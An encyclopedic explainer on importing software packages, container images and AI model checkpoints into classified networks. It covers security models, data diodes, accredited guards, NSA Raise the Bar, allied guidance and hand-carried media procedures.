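# Importing software and AI models into classified networks

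## Classified networks and the software that must cross into them

A classified network is a computer network that a government has approved for storing and moving secret information. It has no ordinary connection to the internet, but the people who work on it still write programs, analyse data and run AI models. Most of the software for that work comes from public sites on the internet, so someone has to bring it into the network.

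The United States classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A network has the same classification as the most sensitive material it may hold. The US military keeps unclassified work on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet through controlled access points, and Secret work on a separate network, SIPRNet. For any transfer between two networks, practitioners call the less classified one the low side and the more classified one the high side. SIPRNet is therefore the high side when a file comes from NIPRNet, and the low side when the file goes on to a Top Secret network.

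An enclave is a network, or part of one, under a single security authority and set of rules. One building can hold many enclaves. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, an explainer from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes large data centers whose enclaves differ in classification and in who may receive their contents. Importing a package into one enclave does not make it available in the others.

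*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses "air gap" strictly, for two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to the other. People also use the term loosely for any network without an ordinary connection to the outside, including one that receives files over an automatic one-way link. In both cases, automatic updates stop working, and administrators have to fetch and install every patch themselves (TechTarget, *air gapping*).

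### Impact Levels and the official who accepts the risk

Much classified computing now runs on cloud services, which the Defense Department labels by Impact Level. The Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA's) *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines the levels. Level 2 holds public and other low-sensitivity data. Level 4 holds controlled unclassified information, which law or policy protects. Level 5 (IL5) adds unclassified data from national security systems, and Level 6 (IL6) holds classified data up to Secret.

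IL5 services can connect to NIPRNet, so the hard boundary for imports lies between IL5 and IL6. DISA requires all of an IL6 service's infrastructure to be separate from the provider's other infrastructure, but expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. The IL6 copy therefore needs ongoing imports to keep up with changes to the commercial product.

DISA's scale ends at 6, and the guide excludes missions above Secret. Officials also use the term Impact Level 7 (IL7) for more restricted data. In May 2026 the Defense Department agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. At the time, it was unclear when the models would become available on those networks.

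None of this can run until an authorizing official, called an accreditor in older usage, signs for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes the authorizing official as a senior official who formally assumes responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. Some risk always remains, and the official accepts it on behalf of the organization rather than certifying that the system is safe.

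Two officials must sign off on the use of a commercial cloud service. DISA's authorizing official first grants the service a provisional authorization at a given Impact Level. The customer's authorizing official then accepts the risk of the particular use. A customer that builds its own system on rented infrastructure must also assemble an assessment package for that system. A research group with a fully approved IL6 cloud can therefore still need approval for a Python library it wants to run there.

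### Why direction matters

The military first worried about shared computers because they might leak classified information. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* recounts that some sites bought machines solely for highly classified work, despite the cost, to avoid that risk. Operating systems could usually keep one user's programs away from another's, but they could not stop a Secret user from tricking a Top Secret user into running a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function that its user would not have chosen.

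Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the work that gave this problem a mathematical form. The model that bears their names gives every active subject *s* (a user's running program, say) and every object *o* (a file) a security level *L*. Two rules then govern access:

- *s* may read *o* only if *L(o)* ≤ *L(s)*: no reading up.
- *s* may write to *o* only if *L(s)* ≤ *L(o)*: no writing down.

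The ban on writing down looks strange at first, since it binds loyal people with the proper clearance. Its target is the Trojan horse, as Multicians, a site on the history of the Multics operating system, explains. A Trojan horse runs with all the access of the person who started it, so that person's loyalty gives no protection. Under both rules together, information can only move up, even when the programs that move it are hostile. (There was a loophole on shared machines. A Trojan horse could vary how hard it worked the computer while an accomplice at a lower level watched the clock. Separate hardware takes away the shared computer that this trick needs.)

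An import is a movement up. Bell–LaPadula permits it.

No single security level fits an object that everyone may read but almost nobody may change. Kenneth Biba examined the problem of tampering in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report from MITRE, a research contractor for the Air Force. One of his examples could describe a public software package today. A logistics program calls a library routine that works out the best route. Everyone should be able to run the routine, so it cannot be secret, but anyone who sabotages it also sabotages the critical program that calls it.

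Biba therefore added a second scale, the integrity level *I*, which measures the harm that sabotage would do. The strict form of the model turns the rules around:

- *s* may read *o* only if *I(s)* ≤ *I(o)*: no reading down.
- *s* may write to *o* only if *I(o)* ≤ *I(s)*: no writing up.

Running a program counts as reading it, because the computer must read the instructions to follow them. If the public internet has lower integrity than the high side, the Biba model forbids the flow that Bell–LaPadula allows.

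A milder variant in the same report, the low-water mark policy, permits the read but then sets the subject's integrity to the lower of its own level and the object's. The report proves that when information passes through any chain of reads and writes, the last object's integrity level cannot exceed the first's. If the policy were applied literally, a workstation that ran one low-integrity package would drop to that package's level and could not modify anything above it until the workstation was reinitialized. Biba called this behavior "rather disagreeable", and a research network that ran under the rule would soon be unable to do its job.

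Applying this to imports is complicated because secrecy and integrity are different scales, and MITRE left open whether they should share the same values. The software on a Secret network can be sloppier than a carefully maintained public library, yet people who work on a high side tend to assume that its tools are sound. *Data Integrity Capacity of Secure Systems* makes the general point that systems intended for confidentiality may carry integrity expectations that nobody has made explicit.

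*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) compares the two models. In the first, information cannot leave a system, so its secrets are safe even after an attacker has compromised it. In the second, a high-integrity system cannot receive anything from lower-integrity ones, so they cannot compromise it. A network that imports software can have the first guarantee but must give up the second. It keeps the first only if nothing can return. A data diode, a link whose hardware carries data only one way, is meant to prevent any return. A memory stick that carries software in and comes out again is a return path. Even with no way out, hostile code can still falsify results, destroy data or disable machines. AFRL accordingly says an approved link between classification levels should prevent both spills from the high side and attacks on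 it.

### What crosses

Four kinds of file make up most of the traffic for AI research. The sizes below are typical, but exceptions are easy to find.

| Item | Contents | Typical size | When its code can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Text that programmers write, plus build scripts | Kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes | On building or running it; reading the text runs nothing |
| Wheel | An installable Python package in a zip archive, often with compiled code | Tens of kilobytes to nearly a gigabyte | On first use, or when Python next starts; installing only copies files |
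| Container image | Layers holding a program with its libraries and system files | A few megabytes to 20 gigabytes or more | On starting the container; unpacking only copies files |
| Checkpoint | A model's weights, the numbers that training has produced | Gigabytes to terabytes | On loading, in some formats |

A reviewer can read a Python package's source code, but installing from source usually runs the package's own build script. A wheel installs without running any of the package's code, though few people can review the machine instructions in its compiled parts. Code from a wheel can still run later, because the wheel can install a small startup file whose commands Python executes every time it launches.

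A wheel usually needs other packages to work. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, comes as a wheel of several hundred megabytes in its version for Nvidia chips, and it needs further packages from Nvidia and others. A package together with everything it needs, directly or indirectly, is called its dependency closure, and PyTorch's runs to several gigabytes. On the internet, an installer fetches the missing packages without the user noticing. On the high side, each missing package stops the installation and becomes another import. A container image avoids this by packing the whole closure into one bundle, but it also includes much of an operating system that the researcher didn't ask for.

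Checkpoints are a matter of arithmetic. A model's parameters are its weights, and the file stores one number for each:

size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, or 28 files if the publisher splits the checkpoint into 5 GB pieces. Rounding the weights to one byte each reduces the total to 70 GB, and rounding them to four bits reduces it to 35 GB, with some loss of accuracy. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB.

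Those figures are for running a model. Resuming an interrupted training run requires much more data, because the common training method keeps extra numbers for each parameter. A common setup stores the two-byte weight, a more precise four-byte copy and two four-byte running averages. That comes to 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB for the same 70-billion-parameter model, seven times the size of the two-byte weights alone.

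Most of a checkpoint is plain numbers. Newer formats contain only these numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, but an older format that is still common can also contain instructions that run when a program loads the file.

### Hashes and signatures

Every route into a classified network needs a way to verify that the file received is the one the sender intended. Most of this verification relies on two tools.

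A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length value, its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes for a one-line script or a 140 GB checkpoint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Staff on the low side record the hash, and staff on the high side compute it again after the transfer. If the two hashes match, the content is the same.

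Shirey notes that for a hash function with an *N*-bit output, about 2^(*N*/2) random inputs give a better-than-even chance that two of them share a hash. For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸ inputs, far more than any computer could try. This method only helps an attacker who can choose both files. Replacing an existing file requires matching the hash already on record, which takes on the order of 2²⁵⁶ tries.

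The easier attack is to swap the file and the recorded hash together. Digital signatures guard against this. The publisher holds two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone may have. Software computes the file's hash and signs it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the private key, an attacker cannproduce a valid signature for an altered file. The public key must reach the high side by a path that the staff trust, or the attacker can swap that too.

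Neither tool shows that a file is harmless. A Trojan horse can have a valid signature, which proves only that the file arrived intact from whoever controls the key.

### What should make an import trustworthy

Biba's model assumes that some outside authority has already judged a piece of software to behave properly. Usually nobody on the high side has made that judgment about software from the internet. Someone must therefore in effect raise an imported file's integrity level before the high side can use it, and the dispute is over what entitles them to do so.

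Advocates of inspection would examine the file itself with a guard, a system at the network boundary that checks each item and passes, alters or rejects it. They rely on dangerous content leaving signs that a filter can find. Defenders of human custody rely on a named, trained person who scans the media, carries it across and answers for it. A newer school cares most about provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who built the file, from what source and by what process. Its supporters doubt that anyone can find a well-hidden flaw by inspecting the finished product, so they would rather control how the product is built. In practice people combine these methods, and they argue about which should take priority when the results conflict or there is no time for all of them.

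Others question how much demand there is for imports. A team that does its research on the low side and transfers only the finished model may need a few very large imports a year, while a team that experiments inside the classified network needs another package whenever an experiment requires one.

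## The case for accredited guards that inspect every file

Supporters of inspection point out that foreign intelligence services want what classified networks hold and have the resources to look for flaws that nobody else has found. A careless import can also lead to a leak. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), published by Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, lists a two-stage attack in which someone on the low side gets malicious software onto the high side, and the software then leaks secrets back down through a return path.

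Supporters argue that this threat imposes two conditions on any cross-domain solution, which is an approved system that controls access or transfer between networks of different classification. Hardware must fix the direction of each flow so that no software flaw can reverse it, and a guard tested by people independent of its maker must examine every item. The US National Security Agency (NSA) bases its cross-domain program on this view, though the program's reported rules are somewhat looser than these conditions.

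Each site's authorizing official accepts every other risk, but a central authority should set a minimum standard for imports because their risk spreads to other organizations. A site on SIPRNet shares that network with many of them, and malicious software that it lets in can reach the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of such "cascaded connections", where a network on one side of a cross-domain solution also connects to a third network that the designers forgot. Without a minimum standard, an official who accepts a weak link exposes people who never agreed to the risk.

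Guards also apply the same rules to every file and record what they did. A person moving files by disc may be less consistent when tired or in a hurry.

### How a diode fixes the direction

An ordinary fiber-optic link can send light both ways, usually along two strands. *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks* (Arnold, 2016), a US Army survey, describes a popular way to build a data diode by modifying such a link so that one end has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver. When the receiver is on the high side, that side cannot send light back, so even an attacker who controlled every computer there could not return any data through that cable unless someone added hardware.

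A firewall, by contrast, blocks return traffic using software rules. An attacker who finds a flaw in the software may be able to change the rules.

The diode's physical simplicity causes trouble for ordinary network software. Most file downloads use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver acknowledges the data and the sender repeats whatever went missing. Even opening a TCP connection requires a reply, so across a diode the download never starts. Engineers solve this with a proxy server at each end:

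1. The low-side proxy accepts the file over a normal TCP connection and sends the acknowledgments itself.
2. It passes the contents across the diode using a protocol that expects no reply, commonly the User Datagram Protocol (UDP).
3. The high-side proxy collects the contents and opens a new TCP connection to the file's destination.

The low-side proxy gets no confirmation that the contents arrived. Arnold pointed out that anything sent while the receiving machine is down is lost. Designers compensate by sending files more than once or by adding extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors, as BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes for its XTS Diode. These measures make loss less likely but use some capacity.

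A diode cannot inspect the data it carries. Its receiver turns pulses of light into electrical signals in the same way whether or not they encode a Trojan horse. A diode that only lets data into a classified network therefore protects the network's secrets but not its integrity. Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration*, a 2020 trade article, gives the example of agencies importing commercial satellite images into classified networks. The diode guarantees that the images travel one way, but it can't check them for malware.

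Many cross-domain solutions have to move data in both directions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires these systems to have isolated upward and downward paths, each with independent security functions. Vendors use similar designs, such as the appliance in Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), which has two one-way paths on separate hardware boards. However, adding a second diode for downward traffic removes the guarantee that nothing can leave. Secrecy then depends on the downward path's filters, which are software or configurable hardware and can contain mistakes.

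### One file's way through a guard

Suppose a researcher wants to bring in a PDF of a scientific paper. This example favors guards, which are well suited to documents. Products arrange the steps differently, and some repeat checks on both sides of the diode.

The researcher logs in to a low-side server and submits the file. The server checks who the researcher is and whether they may send files to the chosen destination. A file gets through only if a rule explicitly permits it.

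The guard next ends the network connection on which the file arrived, a step engineers call a protocol break. An attacker can hide an attack in the network traffic that carries a file, for example in a malformed packet that crashes the receiving software. After a protocol break, none of the original packets continue, so any remaining attack has to be in the file. In the Everfox appliance, the server on the source side terminates every network and application protocol and passes on the data it extracts in simple structures.

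Next, the guard checks that the file, whose name ends in ".pdf", is really a PDF. Anyone can rename a file, so a filter also reads its opening bytes, which identify the format. Another check compares the whole file with the PDF specification, because an attacker can construct one file that is valid in two formats. The guard then checks that PDF is on its list of permitted types.

Several malware scanners examine the file. Australian rules require more than one scanning engine. If two scanners each miss one malicious file in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one malicious file in a hundred gets past both. But if both scanners rely on the same list of known viruses, a new virus gets past both.

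The guard also compares the file with a schema, a formal description of what a file of this type may contain. For a PDF, the schema might permit text, fonts and images but exclude embedded programs. Because the guard rejects anything the schema does not permit, it can stop a previously unseen attack that a scanner looking for known bad content could miss.

Content disarm and reconstruction goes further by rebuilding the document. A filter takes it apart, discards whatever does not conform, and makes a new document from the rest. It does the same to files inside the document, such as images or attachments. Everfox describes a strict version for PDFs, in which the software extracts a description of the content, discards the original and builds a new file. The new file looks like the original, but its bytes are different, so an attack that relied on the original bytes is probably gone. The Australian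 Signals Directorate prefers this approach over detection where possible, because the filter can disable an attack without recognizing it.

The rebuilding software must itself read hostile files, and the PDF format is complicated enough that the software may contain a flaw an attacker could exploit. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises resetting filters for complex formats to a clean state between sessions, so that an attacker who takes over a filter cannot keep control of it.

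The new PDF then crosses the diode. On the high side, another component confirms that the file has been through every filter before releasing it to the researcher's folder. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, a product sheet, describes a guard that the laboratory designed for the US government, which cryptographically enforces the order in which filters run and uses digitally signed rules to set that order. An intruder who controlled one filter therefore could not skip the next one undetected.

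If the guard rejects the file, the researcher may learn very little about why. The Australian guide tells designers not to give low-side users any security-related feedback, since an attacker could use it to refine the next attempt. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for a researcher to fix a file that failed because of an unusual font.

Finally, the system records the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) calls for logs of who authorized the transfer, what moved, when, why, how, and between which places. Staff must fully verify the logs of Secret and Top Secret systems at least monthly. If a component breaks at any point, the usual rule is that the guard blocks everything until staff restore it.

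### Raise the Bar and the office that runs it

The American program belongs to an office within the NSA. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* traces the office's authority to Executive Order 12333 and National Security Directive 42, which deal with intelligence activities and the security of national security systems. The office writes the requirements for cross-domain solutions, oversees their testing and advises the chief information officers of federal agencies. It also researches threats to cross-domain solutions and shares its findings. This work strengthens the case for central control, because a single laboratory or base is poorly placed to know how foreign services attack guards.

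Raise the Bar is the office's strategy for making these systems more secure. It dates from late 2018, according to Route Fifty, and goes beyond the general risk-management controls that NIST publishes. The NSA applies it to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information or that vendors sell for export.

The NSA keeps the detailed standards on government networks, so outsiders know them mainly from summaries and from the products that meet them. Engineers often sum up the design rules as RAIN: security functions should be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable. Two filters from the same developer may share a mistake, so a second filter is most useful when a different developer wrote it. The same reasoning applies to operating systems. BAE Systems offers its diode software on two operating systems and says Raise the Bar requires such variety.

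The hardware rule is narrower than the principle at the start of this section. Route Fifty reported in 2020 that one-way hardware would become mandatory for connections where either end was a high-threat network such as the internet, with a deadline of the end of 2021 for certain networks. Links between two classified networks would not need it. A package from the internet would have to pass through one-way hardware on its way in, but might not have to again when moving from a Secret network to a Top Secret one.

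Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* described a memo that ordered defense and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions, which suggests that central oversight began without a full list of them.

The office keeps a list of products that comply with Raise the Bar (Bachicha, 2022, *Birds of a Feather*). Products undergo two assessments. In the laboratory assessment, independent testers study the design and try to break or bypass the product without connecting it to a customer's network. In the site assessment, assessors examine an installed copy, including its actual filter rules and the networks it connects. The site assessment matters because a careless rule can let anything through, even if the product is sound.

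Before a listed product can be connected, the authorizing officials responsible for the networks must still approve the particular use, and they may approve only part of what the product can do. Arnold gave the example of Radiant Mercury, a government-owned guard that could move data in both directions. The Intelligence and Security Command appeared to have certified it only for transfers from unclassified to classified networks.

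AFRL sets out the order in which a US organization should consider its options:

1. Use a shared enterprise service, or a guard hosted by one.
2. Use an existing product without modification.
3. Modify an existing product, for example by defining filters for new types of data.

The ranking favors options that require less assessment. One assessment of a shared service covers many users, while assessors must test each new modification. Defense Department organizations that work at Secret and below start with their cross domain service element, an office that handles these requests. For Top Secret work, AFRL recommends involving the authorizing official and the guard's provider.

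Australia offers similar advice but also suggests changing the way people work so that fewer transfers are necessary, which American researchers might not welcome. The Australian Signals Directorate is also warier of large shared services. A system designed to meet every need of an organization is harder to test, and each additional network it connects gives attackers another way in.

The Australian guide describes the cost of developing, deploying and supporting a cross-domain solution as "substantial", and says secure operation is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of similar scale. It gives no prices, but lists items that project managers tend to overlook, including cleared staff, specialist administrators, a secure supply chain, and secure transport and disposal of equipment. It also tells owners to include formal assessment in the project schedule and to plan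 for the possibility that assessors will find an unacceptable risk.

Approved gateways also need continuing work. Under Australia's 2026 rules, staff must test a gateway after every configuration change and at least every six months, and assessors must return at least every 24 months. The requirement to test after configuration changes matters most to a research team, because adding a new file type is a configuration change.

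### British and Australian advice on imports

The two governments agree on most of the engineering. Both favor one-way flow, protocol breaks, simple formats and separate checks. They express the advice differently, which affects how easily software imports could fit into it.

The Australian rules are a set of numbered controls. Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires a cross-domain solution between any Secret or Top Secret network and any network in a different security domain. Organizations must consult the directorate when they plan one and must follow its directions. Diodes on these connections need a high-assurance evaluation, the most demanding kind. The controls for files are just as definite:

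- The gateway unpacks archives and decrypts encrypted files so that filters can examine the contents.
- It admits only file types on an approved list.
- It runs executable files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and watches for suspicious behavior.
- It checks any digital signature or cryptographic checksum that a file carries.
- It blocks files that it identifies as malicious or cannot inspect, and holds suspicious ones for review.

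Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has moved in the other direction. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), it asks organizations to start with the data flows they need and the attackers they expect, and then design the whole route. It rejects the idea that cross-domain security is a single appliance between two networks, meant to eliminate risk. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC treats the whole route as a pipeline of functions, each adding confidence in the data as it moves between zones of trust.

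This guidance is replacing earlier British advice that had a large influence on products. The older pattern for importing data was "transform and verify". Tutin, of the filtering company Glasswall, describes a design that follows this pattern, in which software transforms a file into a safer form and a chip with circuits configured for the task then verifies the result. This division of labor addresses the weakness in rebuilding. The designers assume an attacker might take control of the software, which does the complicated and exposed work, so they leave the final decision to a much simpler device that only has to confirm that its input has a plain, predictable form.

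The NCSC is phasing out its old import and export patterns, but it has kept its earlier security principles as a basis for testing products in the medium term. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists the 13 subjects they cover, from network attacks and unauthorized exports to patching and the people who use the system. Vendors still go through this testing, and NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes how one British cross-domain platform was tested.

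The Australian and British approaches partly overlap. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that no cross-domain solution is sufficient alone or secure out of the box, and it wants each one tailored to its use. But the Australian controls specify what to do with an executable file, while under the British approach the operator has to decide and justify the decision. That flexibility may suit a research group with an unusual need, though a cautious official may find the Australian approach easier to approve.

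### Messages, documents and software

Guards work best on data whose format allows little variation. A military position report might consist of a unit number, a time, a latitude and a longitude. A schema can require the latitude to be a number between −90 and 90 and reject any extra character, which leaves hardly anywhere to hide a program. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes a straightforward chain of filters for such fixed-format messages.

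Documents are harder to inspect because their formats allow fonts, links, scripts and embedded files. Conversion makes them safer by changing the format, for example from Word to PDF. Sanitization keeps the format but removes the active parts, such as the macros in a spreadsheet. In *Content Filtering* (2025), New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) judges conversion to be the safer of the two. Both methods work because the reader wants only the words and pictures, which don't depend on the scripts.

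Software offers no such separation. In a wheel or a container image, the active content is what the researcher wants.

| Filter | Fixed-format message | PDF or Office document | Wheel or container image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Can cover every field | Covers the structure | Covers the packaging, but not what the code does |
| Malware scan | Seldom has much to find | Finds known attacks | Finds known malicious code |
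| Sandbox run | Not needed | Possible, by opening the file in a reader | Possible, if the sandbox has everything the code needs |
| Conversion or rebuilding | Rarely useful | Often the strongest protection | Likely to break the program |
| Hash or signature check | Useful if the sender signs | Useful before rebuilding changes the file | Useful if the guard changes nothing |

When a Python wheel arrives, the guard recognizes it as a zip archive and unpacks it. The archive contains Python source files, text describing the package, a list of file hashes, and perhaps compiled libraries. The descriptive text is easy to check against a schema. The source files are also text, but they are programs, so a filter that removed active content would have to remove them. A type check identifies any compiled libraries as executable.

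At this point the result depends on the country, even between New Zealand and Australia, close allies with very similar lists of filters. New Zealand requires agencies to block all executables and active content from entering Confidential, Secret and Top Secret systems, so a wheel is blocked by default. GCSB recommends an exception process for blocked file types with a valid use, and each wheel would presumably have to go through it. Under Australia's rules, executables go to the sandbox instead.

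Wheels are hard to test in the sandbox. A wheel usually contains a library, which does nothing until another program calls it. To test PyTorch, someone would have to install it with all its dependencies, write a program that uses it, and ideally supply an Nvidia chip. Malicious code could also stay inactive until a certain date or when it detects signs of a test.

Rebuilding a file is the best protection for a document, but for software it destroys some of the best evidence that the file is authentic. If the guard only unpacks a wheel and packs it again, the files inside still match the wheel's own list of hashes. The archive as a whole probably has a new hash, though, so it no longer matches the one that the public repository recorded. If the guard alters a file inside, that file no longer matches the wheel's list either.

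A container image makes these difficulties worse. Each of its layers is itself an archive, and a few small text files describe how the layers fit together. A guard that follows the rules has to open every layer and every archive within it, and it may find thousands of files, including command shells and installation tools. The text files identify each layer by its hash, so changing one byte in a layer makes the image invalid unless the guard also rewrites the text. Rewriting the text invalidates a publisher's signature on it.

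A guard can block the image because of its size alone. An attacker can build a small archive that expands until it fills the guard's disk, so guards limit the time, memory and disk space they use for unpacking. GCSB suggests that a guard that reaches a limit should stop inspecting the file, block it and alert an administrator. A harmless 20 GB image could trigger the same response if an operator set the limits for office documents.

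Checkpoints in the newer, numbers-only formats are an exception. Their structure is so simple that a schema check could confirm that every byte belongs to a table of numbers of the declared size. A 140 GB model can have a simpler format than a two-page PDF. However, no schema describes what the model will do when it runs.

### A new filter for every new kind of file

Critics say the program is too slow. A guard passes only the types of data it has rules for, so every new type needs a new filter, a test of that filter and a new decision by an official. The government's own advice confirms this. AFRL classes new filters as a modification, which is the last choice on its list, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that acceptance of one use does not transfer to another. The delays probably affect research organizations more than most. Bachicha, who leads Sandia National Laboratories'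 work on transfer systems, told colleagues that the national laboratories' problems differ from those of the usual customer.

Defenders reply that the delay is the purpose of the process. A guard can inspect files closely because it accepts so few types, while a firewall has to carry whatever an organization's staff need and so can only check it shallowly. Each filter is also a program that reads hostile files, so adding one gives an attacker another target. And anyone who requests a new file type has to explain who needs it and why before the network comes to depend on it.

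Caution can excuse any delay in accepting a new format, but the argument is strong when the format itself is dangerous. Admitting a complicated document type on the day someone asks for it would be reckless. Designers have also reduced the work of adding formats. AFRL's X-ARBITOR lets administrators add one by describing it in a standard language, without changing the guard's code. The description still needs testing, but there is much less to test.

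The objection is also weaker for AI research than it first appears, because the new packages that researchers constantly need rarely come in new formats. Wheels, source archives, container images and a few kinds of checkpoint cover most requests. Once officials have approved a filter for wheels, they can use it on later wheels too.

A document filter makes each document safer, so approving the filter gives some assurance. A filter for Python wheels can confirm that a file is well formed and has no known virus, but it then has to pass the code unchanged. An official who approves the wheel format is therefore accepting code that the guard has not shown to be safe.

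Operators already send software through this kind of hardware. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network* describes a diode system built to bring software patches into a UK government agency's network. A guard could do the same for research packages by admitting only wheels whose hashes are on an approved list. It would enforce the list reliably, since guards are good at exact checks like comparing hashes. But somebody would have to decide which hashes belong on the list, using evidence from outside the guard.

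## The case for scanned media carried by authorized staff

Defenders of hand-carried media want a person rather than a filter to decide what is imported. An authorized employee copies files onto a disc or drive on the low side, scans them, carries them to the high side and signs for the transfer. Engineers call this "sneakernet". It is the only route that keeps an air gap in Shirey's strict sense.

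Their first argument is that a guard is more exposed to attack than a disc. The guard's low-side server accepts files all day, so an attacker who can reach it can send one after another and learn from the results. With a disc, the attacker has to get a malicious file onto it before someone carries it across, then wait for the next trip to try again.

Accountability is also simpler with a disc, because the log has one person's name on it. Australian Signals Directorate (2024) makes users accountable for every transfer they perform. If a guard passes a malicious file, the fault may lie with the filter's developer, the testers, or the official who approved the rules. A person can also notice warning signs outside the file, such as a request for a remote-access tool from a team that studies satellite images.

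Drives can carry very large files. A 20 GB container image might exceed a document guard's limits, but it fits easily on a drive, and one large drive can hold a trillion-parameter model.

Finally, sites that use scanned media don't have to accredit a new device, which matters most to small sites. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) authorizes the classified systems of US defense contractors. About 4,550 of these systems were active, and authorizing one took 64 days on average, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. Many of those systems are probably small, and buying and assessing a guard for each would be out of proportion. Staff can transfer files by disc using machines that are already approved, and they don't need a new filter for a new file format.

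### What the rules require

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets security policy for classified systems across the US government. Its *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media* (2010) gives the minimum rules. DISA still cites this policy in the June 2026 version of its SIPRNet inspection checklist, which STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) reproduces.

CNSS tells agencies to use removable media only where the mission requires it, "not simply for convenience", and to make maximum use of secured network shares, web portals and cross-domain solutions (which include guards). The case for hand-carried media is therefore strongest where those alternatives don't exist or can't transfer the file.

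Contractors follow DCSA's rules. DCSA (2020) set out a full procedure for moving files from a low side to a high side in its assessment and authorization manual. The agency has since replaced the manual with a guide, so current details may differ. Contractors can download the guide from DCSA's authorization system or request it by email, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*.

Before transferring data or writing to removable media at the Pentagon, a person fills in the *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011), a form from WHS, the office that runs the building's services. CNSS's *Reducing the Risk of Removable Media in National Security Systems* (2010), an advisory memorandum, calls for written authorization of each person who may use removable media and, separately, of each machine.

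A data transfer agent then takes over. DCSA required sites to train these agents, appoint them in writing and keep their number to a minimum. Three people sign DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020): a manager who requests the appointment, the agent who accepts responsibility, and a security officer who certifies that the agent knows the rules.

For an import, the combined CNSS and DCSA rules lead to roughly this sequence:

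1. The agent takes a government-owned disc or drive from a trusted supplier and copies onto it only the files that the request covers.
2. A stand-alone computer, connected to no network, scans the media. Staff also confirm that the files are authentic.
3. The agent carries the media to the high side and scans it again before copying anything. DCSA recommended a scanner from a different vendor where possible.
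4. The agent tests whether the high-side machine can write to the media.
5. The agent records the transfer in a log.

CNSS does not say how staff should confirm that files are authentic. Hashes and signatures are the obvious ways, but DCSA's import steps required neither. They also didn't require write-once discs, which are a simple way to pass the write test. A site can add such measures, and DCSA told contractors to follow any extra rules set by the owner of the information.

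DCSA wanted the log to record the date, the requester, the file's name and format, its classification, its source and destination, the number of copies, and the agent's name. CNSS adds a bar code or serial number that links each device to a person, and a report to the organization's leaders every 30 days. After an incident, investigators could use these records to find every machine that received a bad file.

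The write test matters because a drive that a Secret machine can write to may carry classified data out. If the machine could write to the media, DCSA required the site to classify the media at the higher level. CNSS is stricter and tells staff to label media with the highest classification of any system it has been inserted into, so a disc that has been in a Secret machine becomes Secret even if it holds only PyTorch. Where rules conflict, CNSS tells agencies to follow the most restrictive one that still allows them to carry out the mission.

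After an import, CNSS bars staff from using the same device to move data back, or to any other network, unless they have erased or reformatted the device and scanned it again. Discs are cheap enough to throw away, but large solid-state drives cost more and are hard to clean reliably. In March 2026 a contractor representative told NISPPAC that work on procedures for handling classified data spilled onto such drives had stalled, though the Department of Energy said it had finished its own.

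### Stricter rules for exports than for imports

The 2020 manual was much more demanding about files leaving a classified system than about files entering one.

| Requirement in DCSA's 2020 manual | Import, low to high | Export, high to low |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed agent and log entry | Yes | Yes, with a documented mission reason |
| Second authorized person present throughout | No | Yes |
| Malware scans | Two, one on each side | At least one, before the transfer |
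| File types | No list of permitted types | Five simple text and image formats, unless DCSA approves others |
| Executable programs | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Comparison of the copy with the original | Not required | Required |

For exports, the manual told staff to review a program's source code, transfer the source, and compile it again on the low side. It warned that a compiled program's sensitivity was generally impossible to determine without intensive technical analysis. For imports, however, it listed installing and updating software among the ordinary reasons and asked for two malware scans.

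Stricter rules for exports than for imports make sense if the main fear is a leak. An export could reveal a secret immediately, while a bad import can do harm only if it runs and has some means of causing damage. The lenient import rules also make the route useful to researchers. Under New Zealand's rules, a guard would block a Python wheel by default, but a DCSA agent could carry it in.

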